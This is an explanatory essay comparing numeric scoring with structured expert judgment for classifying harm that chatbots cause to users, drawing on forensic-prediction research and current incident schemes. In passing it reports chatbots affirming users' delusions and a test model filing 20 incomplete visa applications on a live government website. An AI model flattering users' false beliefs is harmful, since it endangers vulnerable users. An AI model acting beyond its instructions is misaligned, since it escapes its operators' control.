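# Numeric scores or structured expert judgment for classifying harm that chatbots cause to users

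## What an incident reviewer decides, and the methods available

Incident reviewers read and classify reports that someone came to harm after talking to a chatbot (a program such as ChatGPT that converses in ordinary language), using the transcript if there is one. The reports come from users, relatives, journalists and AI companies' own monitoring systems. A reviewer here can be a person or a team, and may work for a company, a public incident database, a regulator or a university.

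*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared existing definitions, categories and reporting forms and found no standardised system for classifying AI incidents. This makes it hard to compare how reviewers at different organisations classify cases.

Forensic psychologists have worked on a similar problem for much longer. Courts and hospitals ask them how likely a person is to be violent. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review in which statistical rules did at least as well as clinicians' informal opinions, and psychologists have argued ever since over whether to use fixed rules or unaided expert judgment to make predictions about people. Guides that structure the expert's judgment without replacing it with a formula appeared only in the 1990s, and researchers have since compared those with fixed scoring rules. Researchers now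 have a large body of evidence about forecasting violence, but most of an incident reviewer's decisions are not forecasts, so how much of that evidence applies to chatbot harm depends on the decision being made.

### One report, four decisions

The following case is invented. The partner of a 35-year-old man reports that he used a chatbot intensively for nine months. The chatbot affirmed his grandiose belief. He stopped sleeping, lost his job and was hospitalized. He had previously had a depressive episode. Only part of the transcript survives.

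*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, had gathered through a web form. The median age was 35, and 27 of the accounts came from partners. Clinicians who read the accounts found delusions in 102 of them, and 58 of those involved grandiose beliefs. Hospital admission appears in 39 accounts, job loss in 31 and lost sleep in 29. Use counted as intensive if it took up most waking hours or involved repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or ran through the night. The accounts are a fair guide to the reports a reviewer receives, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often chatbot users come to harm, because nobody verified them and they come from people who chose to report harm.

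Suppose the reviewer of the invented case writes "serious". That one word could be the answer to any of four different questions.

One decision is how severe the outcome was. The man lost his job and went into hospital. A discharge letter and a call to his employer would confirm most of this, without requiring any opinion about the chatbot. Rating the severity still takes some judgment. Under the EU AI Act, an incident counts as serious if it leads to "serious harm to a person's health", and somebody has to decide whether this admission qualifies and whether it matters that he may find another job. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes recording separately whether a harm can be remedied.

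Causal contribution, the extent to which the chatbot's behaviour rather than other factors brought about the harm, is harder to judge. The man had had an earlier episode and might have fallen ill anyway. The long sessions might have kept him from sleeping, or an illness already under way might have caused both the sleeplessness and the long sessions. The surviving part of the transcript might include every message in which the chatbot affirmed his belief and none in which it urged him to see a doctor, or the other way round. Like severity, causal contribution is a judgment about the past, but no document can settle it because it depends on what would have happened if the chatbot had behaved differently.

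Official wordings differ in how much they require a reviewer to work out about causation. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) both define incidents by whether an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, a phrase broad enough to include quite weak causal links. The OECD's reporting framework has separate options for a direct cause and a contributing factor. The European Commission's template requires only a likely cause at first, with the root cause to follow in the final report.

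The reviewer may also need to forecast further harm, either whether this man will relapse, perhaps after going back to the chatbot, or whether the same chatbot will affirm other users' beliefs with similar results. Forensic psychology's tools can help with the first question because they were built to compare people, but the second concerns a product, which the company can change overnight. Either forecast can be checked later if it specifies an event and a period, such as readmission within six months. An estimate of how much the chatbot contributed to the man's breakdown, whether half or a tenth, can't be checked against later events.

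The reviewer's last decision is the priority of response, meaning what to do about the report and how soon. It depends on the other three decisions and on staffing, law and values. Existing laws set reporting deadlines on different bases. The EU AI Act sets them by the kind of harm that has occurred, allowing ten days to report a death, two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and fifteen for other serious incidents. California's SB 53, which covers a much narrower class of incidents involving the most advanced models, bases one of its deadlines on a forecast of harm. It normally allows fifteen days, but only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

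Setting priorities seems to involve forecasting, but it also requires judgments that forecasts can't settle. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) argues that anyone who chooses an intervention must believe it will shift the odds of some outcome, including clinicians who say they want to change behaviour and not merely predict it. But two reviewers could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a man who is already in hospital should come before a teenager who is still chatting, and more outcome data would not resolve their disagreement.

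An incident can also rate high on severity and low on causal contribution, or the reverse. A user may die after a single trivial exchange about the weather, where the severity is the highest possible and the chatbot contributed almost nothing. Or a chatbot may reinforce a user's delusion for months, but the family steps in before much harm is done. A single rating for both severity and cause will put both cases somewhere in the middle of the scale and make them look alike.

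### Gathering information and combining it

Grove and Meehl restate Meehl's earlier distinction between the kind of information somebody collects and the way somebody combines it to reach a conclusion. Test scores and impressions can each be combined by a formula or by a person's judgment, so the choice of method is not simply between numbers and experts, as people often describe it. A psychologist may look over a page of precise test scores and form an impression. A formula may also include impressions. In 1941, a researcher named Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. One item was a psychiatrist's view of whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, which was added to the total like any other item.

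For the invented case, gathering means collecting the partner's account, the transcript fragment and whatever the hospital will release, and then coding them. Morrin and colleagues' raters coded each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. The difference between "not mentioned" and "explicitly absent" matters a lot when half the transcript is missing. Gathering can also fail in ways that no method of combining the evidence can fix. The Human Line Project's form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, so a reviewer with only that form might never learn of the man's depressive episode, and would judge the chatbot's contribution without considering the most obvious rival explanation.

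Four methods of reaching the conclusion matter here.

Unstructured judgment is an expert's opinion reached without a required list of factors or a rule for combining them. The reviewer reads the file and writes "high risk". The opinion may be well informed, but nobody else can tell which facts went into it or how much each one counted. Heilbrun, Fairfax-Columbo and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Assessment for Future Offending*, consider unstructured judgment no longer defensible as the sole basis for a forecast of violence given in court.

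An actuarial tool combines a fixed set of items by rule, using weights and risk estimates that come from recorded outcomes. With the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a standard example, an assessor rates an offender or psychiatric patient on 12 items, adds up the score, and looks up the probability of violence over seven and ten years among people with the same total. The assessor does not adjust that probability based on their own opinion.

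Building such a tool for chatbot harm would mean following many reported users and recording which of them came to harm again. *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice* (Fazel and Wolf, 2018) gives a rule of thumb of at least ten recorded outcomes for every item tested, so testing 20 candidate items would require about 200 people who went on to suffer the outcome. The 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed include three suicide attempts and five cases of harm to others. The survey collected data only once, so it could not record what happened to anyone afterwards.

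A fixed-formula score also combines items by rule, but experts choose the weights without outcome data. The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of used such a score. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees and counted how many of 21 factors were present for each man. Experts considered these factors favourable or unfavourable to success on parole, and each counted the same. Wittman's scale had unequal weights, but these were also a matter of judgment, based on how often earlier studies had mentioned each factor and how much importance they had given it. A company could write a score for chatbot incidents in an afternoon, with three points for a hospital admission, two for a lost job and two for an affirmed delusion. Any two reviewers who agreed on the facts would give the invented case seven points, but they would not know how often people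 with seven points come to further harm.

This difference is not drawn consistently in the older literature. Grove and Meehl call Burgess's tally "actuarial" and class both it and fully statistical equations as "mechanical" prediction. Heilbrun and colleagues also require the items to have been selected and validated through research against known outcomes. The stricter usage is better for incident review, because people can easily trust a score with invented weights on the strength of the reputation of tools tested on thousands of followed-up cases.

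In structured professional judgment (SPJ), an expert must rate a set list of factors but reaches the final category by reasoning instead of adding up the ratings. The first SPJ guides appeared in the 1990s, and one established example is the HCR-20, for violence. Developers usually take the factors from a review of published research. The assessor rates each factor, considers anything relevant that the list leaves out, weighs each element as the case seems to warrant, and then gives a summary risk rating of low, moderate or high. Heilbrun and colleagues point out that SPJ and actuarial tools select and code information in much the same way but combine it differently. An SPJ guide becomes a fixed-formula score if the assessor adds up the ratings and reads off a category.

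Some organisations combine scores with reviewer judgment. A score produces the category, and a reviewer can then override it, replacing it with another category.

### Why "7 out of 10" is not an actuarial result

Suppose the reviewer of the invented case writes "risk of further harm: 7 out of 10". This is unstructured judgment written as a number, though it looks like the output of a scoring system. No list determined which facts the reviewer considered, no rule turned them into a 7, and there is no record of how many people previously rated 7 came to harm. The 7 presumably does not mean a 70% chance, and the reviewer might struggle to explain how a 6 would differ. Fazel and Wolf warn that subjective scales, such as ratings from 1 to 5, are difficult to apply consistently and vary from rater to rater. Writing opinions as numbers makes it possible to average and plot them, but does not make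 them more consistent.

If a company sends every case rated 7 or above to a senior clinician, that rule is mechanical even though the rating itself is a judgment. Grove and Meehl counted even cutting a single variable at an arbitrary point as mechanical prediction. If the company also followed up several hundred rated cases and found that 12% of the people rated 7 came to further harm within six months, a 7 would have an actuarial meaning, regardless of how the reviewer had chosen it.

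In the strict sense, an actuarial tool is an option only for the forecast, because its weights must be set against outcomes that can later be observed. A score of "7 out of 10" for causal contribution can't be checked this way, since no follow-up will reveal the true causal share. Researchers could check a severity score against days in hospital or lost earnings, but somebody must first decide that severity consists of those things. For the other decisions, the realistic choice is between a fixed formula and some form of judgment.

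### Measures of performance

A few statistics recur in any comparison of these methods. We can illustrate them with a hypothetical group of 1,000 reported users, 20 of whom come to further harm within six months.

The base rate is how common the outcome is in the group being assessed, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. A rate from one group may not apply to another. In the study by Morrin and colleagues, four of the 185 accounts described a death by suicide, which is also about 2%, but the accounts came from people who filled in a form about harm, so that figure can't be used as the rate among all chatbot users. Incident counts also mislead when they are not compared with the amount of use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares estimates of harm with estimates of exposure, and notes that total harm can grow while the risk per use falls. If reports double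 from 100 to 200 while users triple from one million to three million, the rate drops from 1 report per 10,000 users to 1 per 15,000.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be true cases. If a method flags 100 of the 1,000 users, and 15 of those 100 come to further harm, its positive predictive value is 15%. The method has flagged three-quarters of the users who come to further harm, but the other 85 flags are false alarms.

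The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen true case ranks above a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With an AUC of 0.80, a randomly chosen user who came to further harm will have a higher score than a randomly chosen user who did not 80% of the time. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted probability would not change it.

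Calibration is how closely predicted rates match the rates later observed, which the AUC does not measure. Fazel and Wolf give the example of a tool that predicts a 20% chance of self-harm in its high-risk group when only 10% of the group go on to harm themselves. Such a tool might still rank people very well, so a reviewer who only needs to know whom to telephone first could still use it. A reviewer who has to tell a regulator how many further cases to expect would need better calibration.

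All of these measures need a known outcome. For severity and cause there is often none, and the most that anyone can check is inter-rater reliability: how far independent reviewers agree on the same case. (They may of course agree and both be wrong.) Raw percentages flatter the reviewers when a feature is rare, since two people who nearly always write "not mentioned" will match most of the time without reading very carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

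kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agreed only as often as chance would produce, and 1 means that they agreed perfectly. In the study by Morrin and colleagues, paired raters agreed on 93.5% of accounts about whether the person had lost sleep, and equally often about whether others had been harmed. Kappa was 0.80 for sleep but 0.27 for harm to others. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement on sleep and about 91% on harm to others, which left the raters very little room to show that they could recognise such harm.

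This form of kappa is for two raters who sort cases into categories. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, but it works with any number of raters and allows missing ratings. An alpha of 0.60 means that the raters disagreed 40% as much as they would have by chance. For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases. If reviewers score a batch of incidents from 1 to 10 and the ICC is 0.75, a quarter of the variation comes from differences between reviewers and from error.

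## How chatbot harms are classified today

Research groups, governments and AI companies classify AI harms for different purposes. Researchers want to count harms, regulators need to know which ones a company must report, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has to decide what to do about a user who may be in danger or may endanger others. Most of the schemes cover AI of every kind, from driverless trains to recruitment software, and some have no obvious category for the man in the invented case.

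### Researchers' schemes for public reports

Two linked research schemes draw on the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held almost 1,700 incidents by September 2026. Anyone can submit an incident, but it must be based on something already public, usually a news story. The partner's account in the invented case would not qualify unless somebody published it.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had people classify the incidents by hand. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) explains the reasoning behind CSET's taxonomy. An incident counts as AI harm only if the annotator finds four elements: an entity that experienced the harm, the harm itself, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The harm can be an "event", which definitely happened, or an "issue", which did not happen but reasonably could have.

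The direct link requires that the harm would not have occurred if the AI system had been absent or had behaved differently, though the AI need not be the only cause. Hoffmann and Frase exclude a driverless train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017, because staff had failed to set the brakes after a maintenance check. They include the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the car's model was poor at recognising jaywalkers as pedestrians. Both cases had a mechanical sequence to trace, which the invented case lacks. The test also gives only a yes or a no, so a chatbot that made a small but necessary contribution to a harm gets the same result as one that caused most of it.

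Hoffmann and Frase divide harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material and can be verified by a third party, such as a broken arm or lost income. Intangible harm, such as psychological harm, usually can't be observed directly. If a man developed a delusion and lost his job, the lost job would be tangible harm and the delusion intangible. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Hoffmann and Frase note that some people would call this a disappointment, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Their suggested categories don't include psychological harm, though they said users of the framework could add it. They left severity to future work.

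CSET classified nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators classified each incident independently, colleagues reviewed the results, and the team checked a random selection before publication. These steps catch mistakes, but they don't by themselves show how often the annotators agreed.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker builds on CSET's categories and adds severity ratings. According to its *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The ten original categories include physical harm, financial loss, environmental damage and privacy infringement, but none clearly covers delusions. The tracker's developers later added Psychological Harm, along with Epistemic Harm and Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse.

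The software calls the model twice for each incident (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). In the first call, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms by category and classifies the risk. In the second, it rates the severity of the listed harms without seeing the original reports, because Mylius found that commentary in them had contributed to misclassifications. This presumably makes the ratings less sensitive to how dramatically a journalist told the story. But the second call also can't correct omissions in the first. If the summary leaves out the man's lost job, the rating for financial loss will be too low however good the criteria are. The model writes a short justification for every decision, so a person who looks into an odd rating can often find the error.

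A rating of "negligible" can mean either that no harm of that type was reported or that the harm was trivial. A news story that never mentions a user's mental state therefore gets the same psychological rating as one that describes the user as slightly upset. Morrin and colleagues' raters avoided this problem by coding "not mentioned" and "explicitly absent" separately.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has no overall severity score, and Mylius does not claim that a given level means the same thing in different categories. However, the tracker's *Incident View* has a filter that sorts incidents by their highest rating in any category, "most severe first". Anyone who uses that filter treats a 4 for privacy as equal to a 4 for physical harm.

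On causation, the model records whether a human, an AI or something else was responsible for the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. It also lists possible causes, but does not rate how much the chatbot contributed compared with other causes, such as an earlier illness.

Published checks of the MIT AI Incident Tracker are limited. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on a five-point scale, and a few were much further off. The tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two reviewers rated ten incidents. The reviewers' agreement with each other on severity was only fair, and several models matched their agreed ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. The developers chose the ten incidents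 to span seven domains of AI risk, not to test chatbot cases. Both checks also used only ten categories of harm, so neither seems to have tested Psychological Harm, the category most relevant to chatbot users.

### Official definitions

The OECD (2024) separates incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where harm could happen. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the OECD's definitions, under which an incident requires only some injury or harm to a person's health, while a serious incident requires a death or serious harm to health. techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms* reproduces the definition of a serious hazard as one that "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or a disaster. If the man's partner had stepped in before he fell ill, the nine months of conversation would have been a hazard. The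 OECD attaches no scoring rule to these definitions.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident resembles the OECD's, but the Commission's draft explains it in more detail. The draft's list of serious harms to health, adapted from guidance on medical devices, includes any condition that requires hospitalisation. It also includes "serious psychological disease", defined as disease that impairs significant life activities such as day-to-day functioning. In the invented case, the man's hospital admission alone would meet the severity threshold.

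Whether the chatbot caused the admission in the required sense is less clear. Under the draft, an incident is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. On one reading, this would include a man who would have fallen ill anyway but did so sooner or more severely because of the chatbot. The cause can also be indirect. The Commission's examples are a wrong analysis of a medical image that misleads a doctor, a credit score that costs somebody a loan, a patient wrongly classified as low risk, and a recruitment system that discards good candidates. In each example, a person or organisation acts on a discrete wrong output from the AI, unlike months of conversation in which no single message did the harm.

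The Act first requires "an incident or malfunctioning". The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the provider has stated. A chatbot that agrees with a user's grandiose belief may be behaving much as it usually does, so a reviewer would have to argue that affirming delusions departs from its intended performance. Whether that argument succeeds might depend on what the company had written in its technical documentation.

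The draft covers only high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A general chatbot can also fall into this category. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies that want to keep multi-purpose systems out of it to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation and marketing. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

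The Commission opened the draft guidance for comment in September 2025, when it expected the rules to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's ten- and fifteen-day deadlines therefore do not yet bind the providers of these systems. Latvia's central bank still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

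American federal agencies have recently defined an incident in a way that leaves out most harm to chatbot users. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes voluntary guidance from October 2026 on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises the limits its operator set. An event can qualify even if it harms no one outside the company. The same month, Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website after failing to load the practice form. That looks like a control incident even though the government processed none of the applications. A chatbot that flattered a user for nine months would not meet the definition unless it also compromised its operator's limits.

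### OpenAI's review of conversations

AI companies have much more information than public databases do, including the conversations themselves. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles conversations that suggest a user may hurt other people.

Automated systems first flag conversations and accounts, using tools that range from lists of blocked terms to models that reason about the text. Trained staff then review the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They may conclude that the user has broken the rules or might carry out violence, pass the case on for more detailed review, lower its priority, or dismiss it. A limited number of cases are investigated further, which includes "assessing the overall level of risk using structured criteria". OpenAI notifies the police when conversations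 indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

OpenAI says its referral criteria are flexible because a user who is planning violence may not tell ChatGPT all three of the target, the means and the timing. This is sensible, since a rule that required all three would miss anyone who left one out. But OpenAI does not list the structured criteria in its post or explain whether staff add them up, and it gives no figures for accuracy or agreement between reviewers.

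*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports the first sizable result. OpenAI disclosed the total on 30 October but did not say how many conversations it had reviewed, how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the number compared with earlier quarters. Outsiders therefore can't estimate the positive predictive value of a referral or how many dangerous users the process missed. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to particular measures.

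OpenAI linked to two cases as evidence of success. One involved a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, who spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the investigators had almost no evidence of what the chatbot had contributed, although they had some evidence of the danger he posed.

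For harm to the user, the nearest equivalent is a notification system that OpenAI introduced in May and described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult can nominate a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify this person. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation, aiming to finish within an hour. If they think the concern may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a brief message that includes none of the transcript. Parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's can receive similar alerts. OpenAI has not published the criteria its reviewers apply in these cases either. It said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users'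 privacy.

Both procedures make forecasts about a user who may still be in a conversation. Neither requires the reviewer to decide how badly someone has already been hurt or whether ChatGPT helped cause it. The man in the invented case might have gone unnoticed under both, since his partner describes no threats to others or talk of self-harm. OpenAI did discuss a similar user in its 2025 post, someone who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. It acknowledged that ChatGPT might miss the danger and "subtly reinforce" the belief. It planned to update the model to bring such users back to reality, but the update would not classify the people ChatGPT has already affected.

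### How the schemes fit the definitions

The categories and thresholds in the four public schemes come from their writers' experience and from existing rules. None of the schemes is an actuarial tool, because none was based on data about what later happened to people.

The CSET and EU definitions are closest to a fixed formula, although they produce a category instead of a number. Reviewers use judgment to decide whether each element is present, and the result then follows mechanically because every element is required. A reviewer who doubts the causal link can therefore reverse the result by changing that one answer.

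The MIT tracker is harder to classify because it assigns numbers but doesn't combine them, unless a user sorts by the highest one. A language model chooses each number by applying written criteria. A 4 is therefore more informative than the "7 out of 10" in the invented case, because a reader can look up the criteria the model was told to apply. It is still not based on an observed rate of further harm.

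From the outside, OpenAI's deeper investigation resembles structured professional judgment (SPJ). Staff work from set criteria, consider the context and consult experts, and the threshold for referral leaves room for reasoning. However, an SPJ guide lists factors that other people can read and test, and OpenAI's criteria might equally well feed a score that staff can override. Before this investigation, automated systems select which conversations staff see, so staff can't assess a case that the systems fail to flag.

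| Scheme | Who classifies | Result | Closest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET taxonomy | Two human annotators | AI harm or not, by type | Fixed rule applied to judged elements |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Language model | Five levels in each of 13 categories | Judgment against written criteria, with no total |
| OECD definitions | Whoever applies them | Incident or hazard, serious or not | Definition only |
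| European Commission draft | The company, when it reports | Serious incident or not | Fixed rule applied to judged elements |
| OpenAI, danger to others | Automated flags, then trained staff | Dismissal, ban, investigation or police referral | Apparently SPJ, with unpublished criteria |
| OpenAI, Trusted Contact | Automated flags, then trained staff | Notification or none | Human judgment, with unpublished criteria |

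OpenAI is better placed than the public databases to collect the outcomes an actuarial tool would need, because it knows which accounts it flagged and what its reviewers decided. But its referrals would be hard to interpret. If the police visit a user and no violence follows, the reviewers may have been wrong about him, or the visit may have stopped him. Cases that reviewers considered but did not refer would be easier to interpret, if someone could find out what happened to those users.

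## The case for numeric scoring

People who favour numeric scoring accept that experts must decide which facts matter and find them in the file. But they argue that once somebody has coded those facts, a rule will combine them at least as well as the expert would. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout state this as a general law, the "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling". It holds that, given the same evidence about a social question, statistical rules predict at least as reliably as human experts, and typically more reliably. One of their examples is a formula that predicts the auction price of mature Bordeaux better than professional tasters do.

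### The comparisons since 1954

Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one judges relevance. In all but one, the formula's predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. Meehl did not consider this conclusive. In a passage quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he points out that nearly all the studies involved predicting one of three outcomes: success in training or education, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis. He also complains that readers learn too little about the clinicians' skill.

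One of the studies followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their first-term grades by putting two numbers, high-school rank and an aptitude test score, into an equation. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, had the same two numbers plus further tests, an eight-page personal record and an interview. Their predictions correlated .35 with the men's grades and .69 with the women's, while the clerk's correlated .45 and .70. (A correlation of 0 means the predictions are no guide to the grades, and 1 means they match perfectly.) The differences were not statistically significant, but the clerk needed far less information and no doctorate. Meehl later said it was unethical to charge a patient or the taxpayer ten times as much for a less accurate forecast because it feels warmer to the forecaster.

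Burgess's tally of 21 parole factors had a more mixed result against two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists predicted that a parole would succeed, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the tally. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69%. The psychiatrists' percentages exclude an unknown number of cases they called doubtful, which probably inflates their accuracy.

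Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that the actuarial method had equalled or beaten the clinicians in almost every one. They insisted that researchers test a formula on new cases, because it will look too good on the cases used to set its weights. One of their main examples is the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's rule for telling psychosis from neurosis. The rule adds three scores from a personality questionnaire and subtracts two others. It classified 70% of 861 patients correctly, while the 29 clinicians who judged the same questionnaires averaged 62% and the best of them reached 67%.

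*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. It was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, perhaps half, the two were about equally accurate. An organisation that replaces its experts' informal opinions with a formula should therefore expect a modest gain or a tie, and occasionally a loss. Most of these studies predate structured professional judgment (SPJ), so they provide little evidence about how a formula would compare with an expert using a good guide.

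### Why crude weights work

The psychologist Robyn Dawes found that a formula can predict better than experts even when nobody has worked out the best weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he describes 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon whose teachers later rated their performance. He tried to predict the ratings from an admissions test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's first university. Weights from regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best ones, gave a correlation of .38 when tested on new cases. Weighting the three items equally gave .48, while the admissions committee's own ratings gave .19.

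The committee's figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on only 23 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale. The sample also included only admitted students, so the figure doesn't reflect how well the committee screened out poor applicants. But the same pattern appears in the other studies Dawes reviews, where the judges were clinical psychologists or graduate students. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes.

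| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Researchers built the formula in the second column of figures by finding the weights that best reproduced a judge's own predictions. When the formula then made the predictions, it did better than the judge. It always gives the same answer to the same inputs, whereas the judge might treat the same file differently on a Friday afternoon or after an unusual case. Psychologists at first thought the formula did better because it kept the judge's expertise and removed the inconsistency. Dawes and a colleague then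 tried random weights, keeping only the direction of each item (better test scores always count in favour), and these did about as well. So the judges were useful for choosing the items and knowing whether each counted for or against, but their sense of how much each one mattered added little.

Adding up weak items works because their errors partly cancel. Suppose there are k items on a common scale, each with a correlation of r with the outcome and c with each of the others. The correlation between their sum and the outcome is then

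k × r / √(k + k(k − 1) × c)

With four items, r = .30 and c = .20, this comes to 1.2 / √6.4, or about .47. Together, four poor predictors make a fairly useful one. Changing the weights makes less difference than most people expect. If two items are unrelated, a score that counts the first double still correlates .80 with a score that counts the second double, and the correlation is even higher if the items are positively correlated.

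Regression weights can predict worse than equal weights when the sample is small, because they partly fit chance patterns in it. Dawes suggests that regression needs at least 15 or 20 cases per item to do better than equal weights. The results in the table are consistent with this. Regression was clearly better in the diagnosis study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, but equal weights were slightly better for the grades, which came from only 90 students and 10 items. An incident team with a few dozen followed-up cases should probably not try to estimate weights.

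None of these correlations is high. A dean once told Dawes that the formula's .4 and the committee's .2 were both useless, since "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and asked why the dean assumed that anyone could predict the other 84%.

Two studies, one in medicine and one in social work, suggest that experts are better at coding specific features of a case than at combining them into an overall judgment. In the first, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the coded features did predict survival when a regression combined them. In the second, which Meehl's book describes, skilled readers of case files rated specific factors reliably enough that a crude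 index of those factors correlated .52 with clients' later progress in a new sample of 47. The readers' own yes-or-no forecasts from the same interviews had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. For chatbot incidents, this would be a reason to have a clinician code whether a user had stopped sleeping or held a delusion, and then to calculate the total with a formula instead of relying on the clinician's overall judgment.

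Such formulas can be very simple. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) describes one that Dawes used, which subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 couples who called themselves happy, 28 had a positive score, and all 12 unhappy couples had a negative one.

### When nobody can record the outcome

All of this evidence comes from predictions that somebody could check, unlike most judgments about severity and cause. Dawes nevertheless recommends formulas where no outcome is available. For example, a university would like to admit students who will flourish throughout their careers, but it can't define flourishing precisely or wait 20 years to measure it. It has some idea which qualities help, and Dawes argues that it should put them on a common scale and add them up, because relying on intuition wouldn't supply the missing outcome either.

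His main example is a 1974 dispute in Denver over which bullets police should carry. The police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker from firing back, and opponents feared worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets, so they confused what a bullet should do with what each one did. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which qualities mattered and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those qualities. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the qualities equally. They used this formula to choose a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the existing one, and the city adopted it.

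Denver was a fairly easy case because a bullet that was better on both counts was available. Only eight of the candidates were better on one quality than every bullet that beat them on the other, and any set of positive weights would have chosen one of those eight. When an incident team has to choose between a man already in hospital and a teenager who is still chatting, neither option is better in every respect, so the weights will decide the order. Separating the two jobs would still help, because the company's managers could decide openly how much imminence should count against severity, and clinicians could rate each case without settling that question every time.

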